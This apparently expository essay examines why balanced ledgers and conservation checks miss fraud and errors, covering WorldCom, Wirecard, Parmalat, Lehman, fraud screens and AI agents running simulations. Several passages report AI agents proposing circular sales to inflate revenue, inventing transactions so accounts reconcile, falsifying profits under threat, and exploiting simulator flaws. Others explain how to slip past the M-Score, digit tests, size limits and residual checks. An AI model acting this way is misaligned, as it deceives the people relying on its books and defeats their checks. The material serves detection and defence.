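Pressure can also affect an agent that reviews someone else's books. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents estimate a balance during an audit and then exposed them to other people's views. Pressure from the partner in charge, from peers and from a reviewer at another firm moved their estimates, while pressure from the client's finance chief moved them in only a few settings. A firm that saves the agent's first estimate can see whether the estimate changed and ask what new evidence justified the change. Changing an estimate is not manipulation, and the other person may be right.

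Agents can also mislead without making a false entry. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran competing farms, coffee roasters and shops in a simulated market. The simulator kept the official ledger, so no agent could record a sale that had not happened.

When the researchers gave the two roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell each other goods at inflated prices. If each roaster sells the other $500 worth of coffee for $5,000, both record $5,000 of revenue and neither ends up with more cash. The entries balance and both payments appear in the bank's records, but the sales aren't evidence of demand for coffee.

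The recorded proposals are good evidence of manipulation because they show what the trades were for. The scheme also needs a partner that agrees to it, so testing an agent on its own would not reveal this risk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, while other models often accepted.

The simulator limits the effect on profit by writing down overpriced stock at the end. When it calculates market prices, it ignores sales between firms that have also traded in the opposite direction. In the example, each roaster's $4,500 profit on its sale disappears when the coffee it bought for $5,000 is written down to its real value of $500. The revenue remains, so a guard has to detect the trading pattern as well as check profit.

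Sugiura and colleagues also cite earlier business simulations in which agents colluded on prices or misled suppliers. An invoice can match the payment exactly even if agents colluded on the price, and a supplier's bill can be accurate even if the agent lied to get a discount. A reviewer has to read the agents' messages as well as their books to find this kind of misconduct.

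## Accounting frauds in which the books balanced

Investigators have documented some accounting frauds down to single journal entries, so these cases show in detail what can be wrong in books that balance. In the four cases below, debits equalled credits throughout. People discovered the frauds by comparing the books with other evidence, or by asking for an explanation that nobody could give.

### WorldCom: running costs recorded as assets

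WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, paid other firms to use lines that carried its customers' calls and data. These *line costs* were running expenses and made up about half of the company's total expenses. In 2001 and early 2002, WorldCom deliberately moved $3.5 billion of them into asset accounts, the same error as in the $40,000 repair bill.

Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, traced the entries for WorldCom's board. On July 17, 2001, after the second quarter had ended, an accountant posted two entries:

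| Debit | Credit | Amount | Effect on the quarter's pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction in Progress (an asset) | Line costs | $560 million | +$560 million |
| Selling, general and administrative expenses | Line costs | $50 million | None |

WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for the quarter, but without the $560 million entry it would have reported a loss of $401 million. The $50 million entry left profit unchanged but lowered the ratio of line costs to revenue, which outside analysts followed closely. WorldCom reported a ratio of about 42% throughout 2001, but the true ratio was typically above 50%.

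All the accounting identities held in WorldCom's books. Ignoring tax, assets and retained earnings both rose by $560 million. The cash flow statement ended with the right amount of cash, because treating a cost as an asset only moves the payment from operating to investing activities. The payments were real, so the ledger could also match the bank's records. The US securities regulator, the SEC, alleged that WorldCom overstated its pre-tax income by about $3.06 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002.

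WorldCom had used a different entry in 1999 and 2000. Companies record the bills they expect as a liability called an *accrual*. If the bills turn out smaller, the company properly cancels the excess by debiting the accrual and crediting the expense. The entry is the same whether or not the excess is real. WorldCom used it to cut its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, sometimes without checking whether there was any excess, and sometimes by saving a real excess for a quarter when it needed to report lower costs.

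Employees also changed other records to match. One group retroactively cut the 2001 budget for line costs by $2.7 billion, which hid the gap between the budget and the reduced costs. When the outside auditors planned to test Construction in Progress, staff moved the capitalized costs out of that account and recorded $544 million of them as ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Agreement between internal records is weak evidence if the same people can change all of them.

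The false entries did not match what the company was building. WorldCom told investors to expect about $5 billion of capital spending in 2002, but its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, limited the department that did nearly all of that spending to $2.4 billion. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment supplier, complained that they were not getting their fair share of the spending. Robert Pierson, a director in the WorldCom department, asked the controller, David Myers, about the difference, and the answers made Pierson more concerned. When another project gave Pierson full access to the accounting system, he found the entries within minutes.

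WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries separately in June 2002. They questioned the accountant who had posted one of them, then that accountant's superiors, until Myers admitted he had no support for the entries. The auditors had come close to finding them six months earlier, when a chart listed $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the total, under "Corporate". One of the auditors asked what the projects were, but the final audit report left out most of the amount and explained the omission in a footnote.

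### Wirecard and Parmalat: money that did not exist

Wirecard, a German payments company, said that partner firms handled part of its business and that trustees held the resulting cash in escrow accounts in Asia. On June 22, 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion of this money was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that half of the company's stated revenue did not exist.

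Two balanced entries are enough to create such an asset. This example uses an invented commission of €100 million:

| Step | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Record a sale that never happened | Receivables, €100 million | Revenue, €100 million |
| Record a payment that never arrived | Cash in escrow, €100 million | Receivables, €100 million |

The statements agree with one another after both steps. The only check that could fail is the comparison with the bank, and only if the figure the books are compared against really comes from the bank.

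Wirecard hired the auditors KPMG for a special investigation after the Financial Times had questioned its business. As evidence of transaction volumes, KPMG had to rely on screenshots from the systems of Wirecard's partners and minutes of meetings. The NZ Herald quotes its conclusion that "this evidence is not sufficient from our point of view". Wirecard's own summary, *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), stated that the existence and amount of the partner revenue had been verified, and listed balance confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents KPMG had received.

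Seven weeks after that report, Wirecard's regular auditor, Ernst & Young, could not confirm where the money was. Wirecard then acknowledged evidence of "spurious balance confirmations" (Thomson, 2020, *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing*). The company's former head of accounting later admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested, according to The Irish Times.

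The Italian food company Parmalat had done something similar almost two decades earlier. The SEC's *Complaint* (2003) alleged that Parmalat's 2002 accounts overstated its assets by at least €3.95 billion. A subsidiary called Bonlat supposedly held that amount at Bank of America in New York, and according to the SEC, its auditors accepted a forged confirmation. A later SEC complaint alleged that cash and securities were overstated by at least €2.4 billion at the end of 2002, and used the €3.95 billion figure for the overstatement of total assets at the end of 2003.

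The forged confirmation was dated March 6, 2003, and the asset it supported passed a full audit. On December 17, the bank told Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, that it had no account in Bonlat's name, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*.

Parmalat also told investors that it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own debt. The cash did not exist, and the debt was still outstanding. This claim can be recorded in one balanced entry that debits Debt and credits Cash by €2.9 billion. The entry removes a false asset and a real liability together, so the auditor no longer has a false bank balance to confirm. Bondholders could then contradict the books, because they still hold the debt.

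### Lehman Brothers: borrowing recorded as a sale

In a *repurchase agreement*, or repo, a bank raises cash overnight by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back at a slightly higher price. It works like a loan, and banks normally record it as one. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, used a version called Repo 105, in which it handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash. Institutional Investor quotes the court-appointed examiner's finding that accounting rules then permitted Lehman to record this as a sale.

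The table compares the entries for $50 billion, ignoring the extra 5% and assuming that the bank uses the cash to repay other debts.

| Step | Ordinary repo | Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the cash | Debit Cash, credit Repo Borrowing | Debit Cash, credit Securities |
| Repay other debts | Debit Other Debts, credit Cash | Debit Other Debts, credit Cash |
| Balance sheet afterwards | Same size as before | Assets and debts both $50 billion lower |

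A bank with $700 billion of assets and $25 billion of equity has assets worth 28 times its equity. The Repo 105 entries reduce the ratio to 26. After the quarter ends, the bank buys the securities back and the ratio returns to 28. Lehman removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet at the end of 2007, $49 billion a quarter later and $50 billion the quarter after that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal.

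The cash and the trades in this case were real, so a bank or trading partner could truthfully have confirmed them. The balance sheet misled readers because it showed an unusual day. Comparing the quarter-end figure with the average for the quarter would have revealed the dip, but investors did not have the daily figures.

Repo 105 is also the hardest of the four cases to call fraud, because the rule arguably allowed each entry. After Lehman went bankrupt, Valukas (2010) devoted a volume of *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* to it. The Economist (2010) describes the evidence of intent, none of which was in the journal entries. The transactions cost more than ordinary repos, Valukas saw no legitimate business reason for them, and employees called them "window-dressing" in emails. Lehman ran them through London because it could not find an American lawyer who would agree that they were true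 sales.

### How people find fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, a broader sample than the four famous cases, which could be unusual. Account reconciliation, the method closest to an invariant check, exposed only 5% of these frauds. Tips exposed 43%, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors.

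These are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how well each method works. They leave out any theft that reconciliation deterred, for example. Frauds exposed by reconciliation had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips. This could mean either that reconciliation works quickly or that it finds simpler schemes. The cases also come from examiners who chose to submit them. About 90% involved theft or misuse of assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, and those lasted a median of 24 months.

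To conceal their fraud, perpetrators created false physical documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%. They created false journal entries in 9% and forced or altered an account reconciliation in only 7%. People who defraud their employers tend to forge the evidence behind the numbers, as at Wirecard and Parmalat, so the books still balance.

### How much fraud nobody finds

All these figures leave out undetected fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated its extent from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists began looking for other scandals among them.

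The estimate needs two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have been as honest as other companies beforehand, and the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of their fraud. Then

share of fraud normally detected = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at former Andersen clients

For example, if 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, that would imply that a third of fraud is normally detected.

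Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The results depended on the kind of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
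| All securities fraud in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate of the share of frauds that come to light is 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by 33% gives the main result, that about 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

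If the scrutiny missed some fraud at Andersen's clients, the true share detected is lower and fraud is more common than 10%, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. If the other assumption is wrong and Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, detection elsewhere would look worse than it was, and the estimate would be too high. Eight measures of misconduct showed no sign of unusual dishonesty in the years before the collapse, and the two groups did not differ reliably in 2004–2006 either.

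The 10% figure applies a detection rate for auditing problems to a broader class of securities fraud, and its interval doesn't account for this mismatch. Using the 47% detection rate for the broader class would give about 7%. That class also includes companies with accurate books that failed to disclose something else, such as price fixing. All the cases are allegations that the companies settled. A 2014 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the detection rate at a quarter and the prevalence of fraud at one company in seven, which shows how much the estimate depends on such choices.

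The conclusion that most corporate fraud goes undetected is more certain than any estimate of the exact share. The famous cases show only how detected frauds were discovered, and the undetected ones may be better hidden.

### Screening for unusual figures

Some tests look past the identities and ask whether the figures are plausible. The best known is the M-Score, which Messod Daniel Beneish introduced in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). It identified about half of the manipulators in the study before the public knew about them. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, gives the formula:

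M = −4.840 + 0.920 × receivables index + 0.528 × gross margin index + 0.404 × asset quality index + 0.892 × sales growth index + 0.115 × depreciation index − 0.172 × overheads index + 4.679 × accruals ÷ total assets − 0.327 × leverage index

Each index compares one year with the year before, so a value of 1 means no change. For example, the receivables index rises when customers appear to be paying more slowly, which happens when some sales are fictitious. Accruals are the part of profit that has not arrived as cash. A company with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48, and a score above −1.78 flags a company as a likely manipulator.

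Wirecard scored −1.161 for 2017, three years before it collapsed. Its sales had grown by 45%, and its accruals were 20% of its assets. WorldCom scored −2.654 for 2001, lower than a company where nothing has changed. Capitalizing line costs raised its profit and its operating cash flow by the same amount, so accruals did not grow. It also kept the profit margin steady, and a worsening margin would have raised the score. A company's score can also fall below the cutoff from one year to the next. Satyam, an Indian technology company that admitted in January 2009 to inflating its profits for years, scored 0.703 for 2007 but −1.835 for 2008, just below the cutoff.

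False alarms are a bigger problem than misses. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish is a professor, gives an example based on newer models, which find more fraud than the M-Score but also raise more false alarms. Out of 10,000 companies, 60 are fraudulent:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 42 | 18 |
| Honest | 3,976 | 5,964 |

Only 1% of the flagged companies are fraudulent. Among companies that pass, 0.3% are fraudulent, half the 0.6% rate before the screen. Some of the companies counted as honest may be undetected frauds. If the 60 known cases were only a third of the total and the screen had flagged all 120 others, 4% of the flagged companies would be fraudulent.

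*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models and found that even the best raised more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. Beneish and Vorst estimate that an auditor gains $156 million on average from catching a fraud and loses $1.2 million on average from a false alarm, so an auditor would break even at 130 false alarms per fraud. With the median figures, $6.5 million and $0.3 million, the auditor would break even at about 22. They conclude that all the models cost auditors more than they save, but that the M-Score is worthwhile for investors. Beneish designed the M-Score, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

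A forger who knows the M-Score formula can work around it. If Wirecard's accruals had been 6% of its assets instead of 20%, with everything else the same, it would have scored about −1.82 and passed. One way to lower accruals is to record fictitious sales as collected in cash, which requires a forged bank statement. The M-Score still helps, because a forger who evades it this way has to make a false claim that can be checked with the bank.

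Digit tests look at the amounts themselves. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the first digit is d with probability

log10(1 + 1/d)

In a ledger that follows *Benford's law*, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who make up amounts often spread the first digits more evenly, so a digit test measures how far a ledger departs from these shares.

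The chance that a first-digit test catches a forger depends mostly on how many entries are false. Suppose a ledger has 10,000 entries, and the invented ones start with each digit from 1 to 9 equally often. If 1,000 are invented, the share starting with 1 falls from 30.1% to 28.2%, about four standard errors below expected. If 100 are invented, the share falls by only 0.2 points, well within normal variation. WorldCom capitalized $3.5 billion with only a few entries, so the test would have had almost no chance of finding them.

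Honest ledgers can also fail a Benford's law test. At the usual 5% significance level, the test flags 5% of ledgers that follow the law perfectly, and many more of those that have no reason to follow it. For example, a company that sells a $49 subscription will have far more amounts starting with 4 than the law predicts.

Digit tests are also easy to defeat. Raising 10 to a random power between 2 and 5 gives amounts from $100 to $100,000 that follow Benford's law. An agent that can run code can do this in one line. Digit tests are therefore most useful against people or agents who don't expect them.

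WorldCom's entries were easiest to find by their size. Accountants posted large, round amounts after the quarter had ended, with no supporting documents. A guard can list such entries for a person to review, but an agent that knows the size limit can evade this check too by splitting one large entry into many small ones.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Accounting software normally refuses an entry whose debits and credits differ. This keeps out most frauds that would unbalance the books, so nearly all the frauds that do get recorded leave the books balanced. The number of famous frauds with balanced books therefore can't be used to estimate how many balanced books are fraudulent.

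The cases show that the balance check offers little protection against deliberate deception. Practically all ledgers pass it, whether honest or fraudulent, so a pass barely changes the odds of fraud. This applies equally to AI agents, because it depends on the accounting equation, not on who posts the entries.

Human fraud rates don't apply to agents. The 10% estimate from Dyck and colleagues is a share of large companies in a year, and it reflects the choices of executives around 2000. It doesn't measure the share of an agent's entries or monthly closes that are false. It also leaves out honest mistakes, which are probably the larger problem with agents.

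The motives also differ. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his company shares and needed the price to stay high. An agent owns no shares, but it may falsify figures because its training rewarded totals that agree or because its instructions stress a target. The models in AccountingBench invented transactions to make accounts reconcile, though they had nothing to gain in the human sense. Investigators of human fraud often ask who benefited, but that question is much less useful for agents.

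Fear of punishment restrains at least some people. In the cases ACFE collected, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. An agent has no career or freedom to lose. It is unclear whether the prospect of retraining or replacement can deter one, and threats may backfire. The agents Lu and colleagues studied falsified profits under threat of dismissal. The law can still punish the people who deploy an agent, which gives them a reason to check its work.

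The need for accomplices also makes human fraud harder to sustain. Sullivan could not capitalize line costs without help from several departments, and by the end of 2001 some employees were refusing. One wrote to a manager, "I will not be a part of it". The entries continued because other people made them, often out of fear for their jobs, and nobody told the board. But any one of those employees could have exposed the fraud. If a business gives the work of all these departments to copies of one model, a flaw that leads one copy to accept a false entry may lead them all to accept it.

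Agents are easier to investigate in one respect, because their operator can record every message and command. At WorldCom, by contrast, senior managers told employees not to discuss some of the entries in writing.

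## Judging engineering results that obey conservation laws

Two water pipes in a plant join into one, and each of the three has a flow meter. The true flows are 40 and 60 litres per second in the branches and 100 after they join. An agent reports 43, 62 and 105. Since 43 + 62 = 105, the residual (inflow minus outflow) is zero, even though all three figures are wrong.

This can happen without intent to deceive. If an agent applies the same wrong conversion factor to every meter, making each figure 5% too high, it will report 42, 63 and 105, which also balance.

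### Errors that leave no residual

Engineers often take more measurements than they strictly need, so that a faulty meter will disagree with the others. *State estimation* combines all the readings to infer the quantities of interest. It starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of true quantities (the two branch flows), z is the list of readings and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H converts x into what each meter should read, which for the three pipes is x1, x2 and x1 + x2. Software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, usually by least squares, and calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂.

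Suppose only the first meter is wrong and the readings are 43, 60 and 100. The best fit is 42 and 59, with a total of 101, so every reading is 1 away from its fitted value. We can tell from the residuals that a meter is faulty, but not which one.

Now suppose the readings contain an extra error of the form Hc, where c is any list of changes to the true quantities. Then

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the readings that the meters would give if the true quantities were x + c. The estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residuals are

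(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before. In the example, c is (3, 2) and Hc is (3, 2, 5), which turns 40, 60 and 100 into 43, 62 and 105. This is the earlier null-space argument applied to noisy measurements.

Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result for power grids in 2009. Grid operators use residuals to find and remove bad readings, but *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows that an error of this form can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residuals. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that an attacker usually has to alter several meters in a coordinated way. Independent faults rarely combine in this way, so residuals usually expose them. But an agent that writes all the readings in a report itself can easily coordinate its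 errors.

The known remedy is to secure some of the measurements independently so that nobody can alter them. An undetectable error must then be zero at every secured meter. Securing only the total in the example is not enough, because 43, 57 and 100 would still pass. Securing the total and one branch forces both parts of c to be zero. In general, the secured meters must be able to determine all the unknown quantities by themselves, which takes at least one secured meter per unknown. When an agent handles the data, the guard has to read those meters directly rather than through the agent.

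### What a tolerance can hide

Meters never agree perfectly, so a check needs a tolerance, and a real loss can be small enough to fall within it. Suppose a water tank leaks 3 cubic metres a day, and random meter error in the daily balance has a standard deviation of 5 cubic metres. A check that raises an alarm when the balance is off by more than 10 cubic metres would do so on 4.6% of days without the leak and 8.5% of days with it. A week of results would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

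Adding up the residuals works much better. After 100 days the tank has lost 300 cubic metres. If the daily errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is 5 × √100 = 50 cubic metres. The loss is six times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The loss would reach two standard deviations after about 11 days, because it grows in proportion to the number of days, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

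This test fails if a meter is biased. If the outflow meter reads 3 cubic metres a day too high, the error exactly cancels the leak and the total stays near zero. If the tank is sound but the inflow meter reads 3 cubic metres a day too high, the total after 100 days will look just like a leak. Collecting more data doesn't help in either case, so someone has to calibrate the meters against a known volume of water.

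In simulations, errors from rounding and finite time steps can hide real faults, just as meter errors can. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, studied Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm used to train and test AI models. At its standard time step, numerical error changes the arm's energy by about 0.36% when it should stay constant. This drift hid every error they introduced into a mass or length, up to 30%. With a time step a quarter as long, the drift fell to 0.0004%, and the energy check located errors as small as 0.1%.

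The check could detect a wrong mass only because it calculated the energy with the right one. An arm with the wrong mass is still physically possible and conserves its own energy, so if an agent enters the same wrong mass in both the simulation and the check, energy will appear to be conserved.

### Making learned simulators obey the law

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a physical system will behave, usually much faster than a conventional simulation. Nothing in ordinary training forces its predictions to conserve mass or energy. Developers can add a *penalty*, so that training minimizes

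prediction error + λ × violation of the law

where a larger λ makes violations more costly. They can also enforce the law *by construction*, for example by correcting every prediction before the network outputs it. *Adaptive Correction for Ensuring Conservation Laws in Neural Operators* (2025) takes the second approach, partly because a very large λ often makes training unstable.

Correcting a prediction to conserve mass can still leave individual values wrong. For example, three connected tanks hold 100 cubic metres of water in total, and the true volumes are 40, 35 and 25. A network predicts 50, 30 and 23, which add up to 103. Subtracting 1 from each gives 49, 29 and 22, which add up to 100. Mass is now conserved, but the prediction for the first tank is still wrong by 9 cubic metres.

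The correction reduced the sum of the squared errors from 129 to 126. This kind of correction can never increase that sum, because it removes only the part of the error that violates the conservation law. Here that part was small, so the correction helped only a little.

Gao (2025), in *An Exterior-Embedding Neural Operator Framework for Preserving Conservation Laws*, found that strict conservation improved accuracy on several problems, including shallow water. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found no such benefit from a penalty. They trained 84 networks to predict Acrobot's motion and penalized predictions that broke exact constraints, such as the rule that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add to 1. At the largest penalty weight, violations fell by 21%, but the error in predicting a single step grew 64-fold. The networks did not follow the true motion for longer at any weight than they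 did without the penalty.

These results are compatible because a penalty makes a network trade accuracy against the constraint, while a well-designed correction doesn't. The Acrobot constraints are geometric, so the experiment provides little evidence about penalties for losing mass or energy. It does support judging a learned simulator mainly by its predictions, because among the networks trained without a penalty, single-step error was a better guide to long-term accuracy than the size of the violations (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.77).

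### Low residuals and wrong solutions

A *physics-informed neural network* goes further by using the governing equation itself as the training target. The network proposes a solution, such as the temperature at every point and time, and training reduces the equation's residual at a chosen set of points. Musah cites work from 2021 in which such networks gave wrong answers to simple problems that conventional methods solve easily.

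A false solution can satisfy an equation at every point where training checks it. Suppose a cup of coffee starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C and cools at a rate proportional to the difference, and training checks the equation once a minute. A false solution could cool at the right rate at the start, drop to 20°C before the first minute is up, while the real coffee would still be hot, and stay there. The residual would be zero at every check, because the starting rate is correct and coffee at room temperature should not change.

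In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) plotted the residual in standard examples of failure and found that it was small at the training points but not between them. Regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, made the failures disappear. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) instead attributes the failures to training that stops too early and to low arithmetic precision. Each explanation could be right for different problems. Anyone judging a finished solution can test for overfitting by calculating the residual at points not used in training, which is equivalent to running held-out tests on a program.

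Measuring residuals at new points doesn't catch every error. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (Musah, 2026) compared 64 pairs of networks on two problems involving a quantity and its gradient, which is how fast the quantity changes from place to place. One network in each pair calculated the gradient from the quantity, so the two always matched. The other output them separately, with a penalty for any mismatch. The network that broke the match often had the lower residual, even at held-out points.

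In 53 of the 64 pairs (83%), the second network had the lower residual, typically by a factor of about 34, but its gradient didn't match its own quantity. It could satisfy the equation more easily because its gradient didn't have to belong to a real solution.

The 83% figure applies to a weak penalty, with λ set to 0.001 in every pair. When Musah tried a λ of 1 in a separate fluid problem, the penalized network's residual was about 18 times *higher* than the other network's, so choosing the network with the lower residual would have given the right answer. The study counts broken requirements rather than measuring distance from the true solution. Musah's practical advice to reject any candidate that breaks a known requirement before comparing residuals is still sound.

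In Musah's most worrying example, a network solved for a stirred fluid and passed every check, but its design nudged the solution towards swirls at four chosen places. Musah then removed the stirring from the equation and retrained the network. The new solution also passed, and it had 95% as much swirling as the first, so the swirls came almost entirely from the network's design. A reviewer can request this simple test for almost any simulation, removing a supposed cause to see whether the effect goes away.

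Solutions with similarly small residuals can still differ in ways that matter to an engineer. *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which two methods gave substantially different patterns of flow and magnetic field.

### Simulations that agents set up

Most engineers who use agents ask them to run a conventional simulator, which usually conserves mass well if the run finishes. The agent still has to choose the geometry, the mesh (the grid of cells on which the simulator calculates), the physical models and the boundary conditions, so a simulation can conserve mass even if the agent has modelled the wrong building. *AutoMOOSE* therefore has one agent check whether a run worked and another try to disprove its result.

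*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a finished run was right. Agents received a written description of a flow problem and had to set it up in OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source simulator. The basic cases were variations on OpenFOAM's tutorials, and experts created the advanced ones. The table shows the results for the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

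| | Basic (110 cases) | Advanced (16 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Run finished | 83.6% | 62.5% |
| Finished and physically accurate | 33.6% | 25.0% |
| Share of finished runs that were inaccurate | 60% | 60% |

In one advanced case, the description gave the positions of two square obstacles, but the agent built the wrong geometry.

The accuracy standard was also generous. It allowed a squared error of up to 10% of the squared true values, which means a typical error of about 32% (the square root of 0.1). Many engineers would reject a wind speed or pressure that was wrong by that much.

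A separate set of 24 problems required models to write their own solvers. Most of the commercial models wrote code that ran on more than 60% of the problems. To succeed, the code also had to be accurate and *converge*, meaning its error shrank as the grid and time steps became finer. The best model succeeded on only 14%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later agents have done better. FlamePilot, an agent described in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026), succeeded on 7 of the 16 advanced cases (43.8%), compared with the earlier 4. The difference is only three cases, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

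Success rates also depend on how correctness is judged. ChatCFD, another agent, finished 82.1% of its runs and scored 68.1% for physical fidelity. The fidelity score came from checking the conditions, physical models and main features of the flow, so it isn't comparable with a rate based on numerical error.

The ChatCFD figures come from *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, by Qu, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026). For a stricter test, they gave an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 30 tasks on wind around buildings and tried to recalculate its reported results from the raw output of its simulations. The agent earned at least 60 points, the maximum for complete files and records, on 28 tasks, but it earned credit for its numbers on only six.

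The physics may still have been right in the other 24. In one task, the agent had to compare air flow in three cases with different heating. It finished all three simulations but left some of the raw wind speeds out of its evidence, so nobody could confirm its main result.

The researchers then added software that checked the agent's settings against the task's requirements and its reported figures against the raw data. After that, the same AI model reviewed the work. In the heating task, this review found that a condition at the ground didn't match the instructions, and the agent had to rerun all three cases. The first attempt had finished despite this error, so finishing a run is weak evidence that the result is correct. A check that tested only conservation would not have flagged either attempt.

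With these checks, the agent earned numerical credit on 17 tasks instead of 6 and took about 20% fewer steps. Most of the improvement came from tasks about the wind entering the simulated area. The average score on the full building simulations barely changed, from 67.4 to 68.6. Qu and colleagues ran each task only once per setup, with a single model, so the exact gains could easily differ in another test.

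None of these benchmarks covers the strongest models of late 2026, but *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests them on a related skill. It gives agents a simulator that lacks some of the physics and asks them to work out the properties of a system. At their default settings, most agents confidently reported wrong values, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reported correct ones. Claude 5.5 models succeeded when they reasoned for longer, but older models did not.

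A conservation check is a poor way to find missing physics. For example, a pendulum simulation that leaves out friction will conserve mechanical energy better than a real pendulum does.

Comparing predictions with data is more useful, but only if the data cover the conditions that matter. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes an agent that had to discover the laws of a simulated world. The agent proposed a law that matched every held-out trajectory to within the noise but had the wrong force. It had experimented only in mild conditions, where the wrong law and the right one give the same results.

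### Optimizers that exploit a simulator

Agents often use simulators to search for a better design. This adds optimization pressure, because the search favours designs whose performance the simulator overestimates.

In *An Agent-Driven, Cross-Validated Inverse-Design Pipeline for Dielectric Metasurfaces* (2026), Lio, Caputo and colleagues had a coding agent search for a patterned silicon surface that deflects light by 50°. Their checklist required the transmitted and reflected light to add up to the incoming light within 1%. Designs that passed the checklist went to a second simulator that uses a different method.

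For one polarization of light, the first simulator had calculated an efficiency of 67.9%, but the second gave 62.8%. Energy balance can't reveal such an error, because light wrongly counted as transmitted is missing from the reflected light, so the total stays the same. The usual convergence test had also missed it, because a more detailed calculation changed the average efficiency only from 74.3% to 73.5%, which most researchers would accept. When the agent increased the detail much further, the first simulator's figure for that polarization fell to 63.6%.

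Lio and colleagues point out that the first simulator alone could not show whether the search had favoured shapes that increased that simulator's error. The second simulator was also sometimes wrong. For a later design, it gave values of 1,292 and 1,908 for a property whose correct value was about 1,000, because its grid didn't fit the structure evenly.

Some searches exploit much larger faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects early examples, including simulated creatures that evolved to swim by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the calculation pushed them along. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent AI systems also learn to break the intended constraints of their training environments and do things their developers thought impossible. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*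 (2026) warns that an agent trained to control air flow may learn to control features that exist only in the simulation, such as an artificially blurred shock wave.

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), an AI system looked for arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy over a day. Its first designs appeared to be about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels floated in the air. After the researchers penalized unsupported panels, the system produced overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator missed the shadows between them, so several panels could collect the same light.

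With both faults fixed, the best design produced 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area.

A coding agent and a human expert found these exploits by examining the designs. An energy check could have caught the second one, because the panels can't intercept more sunlight than falls on the structure:

intercepted power ≤ sunlight per square metre × area of the structure's shadow

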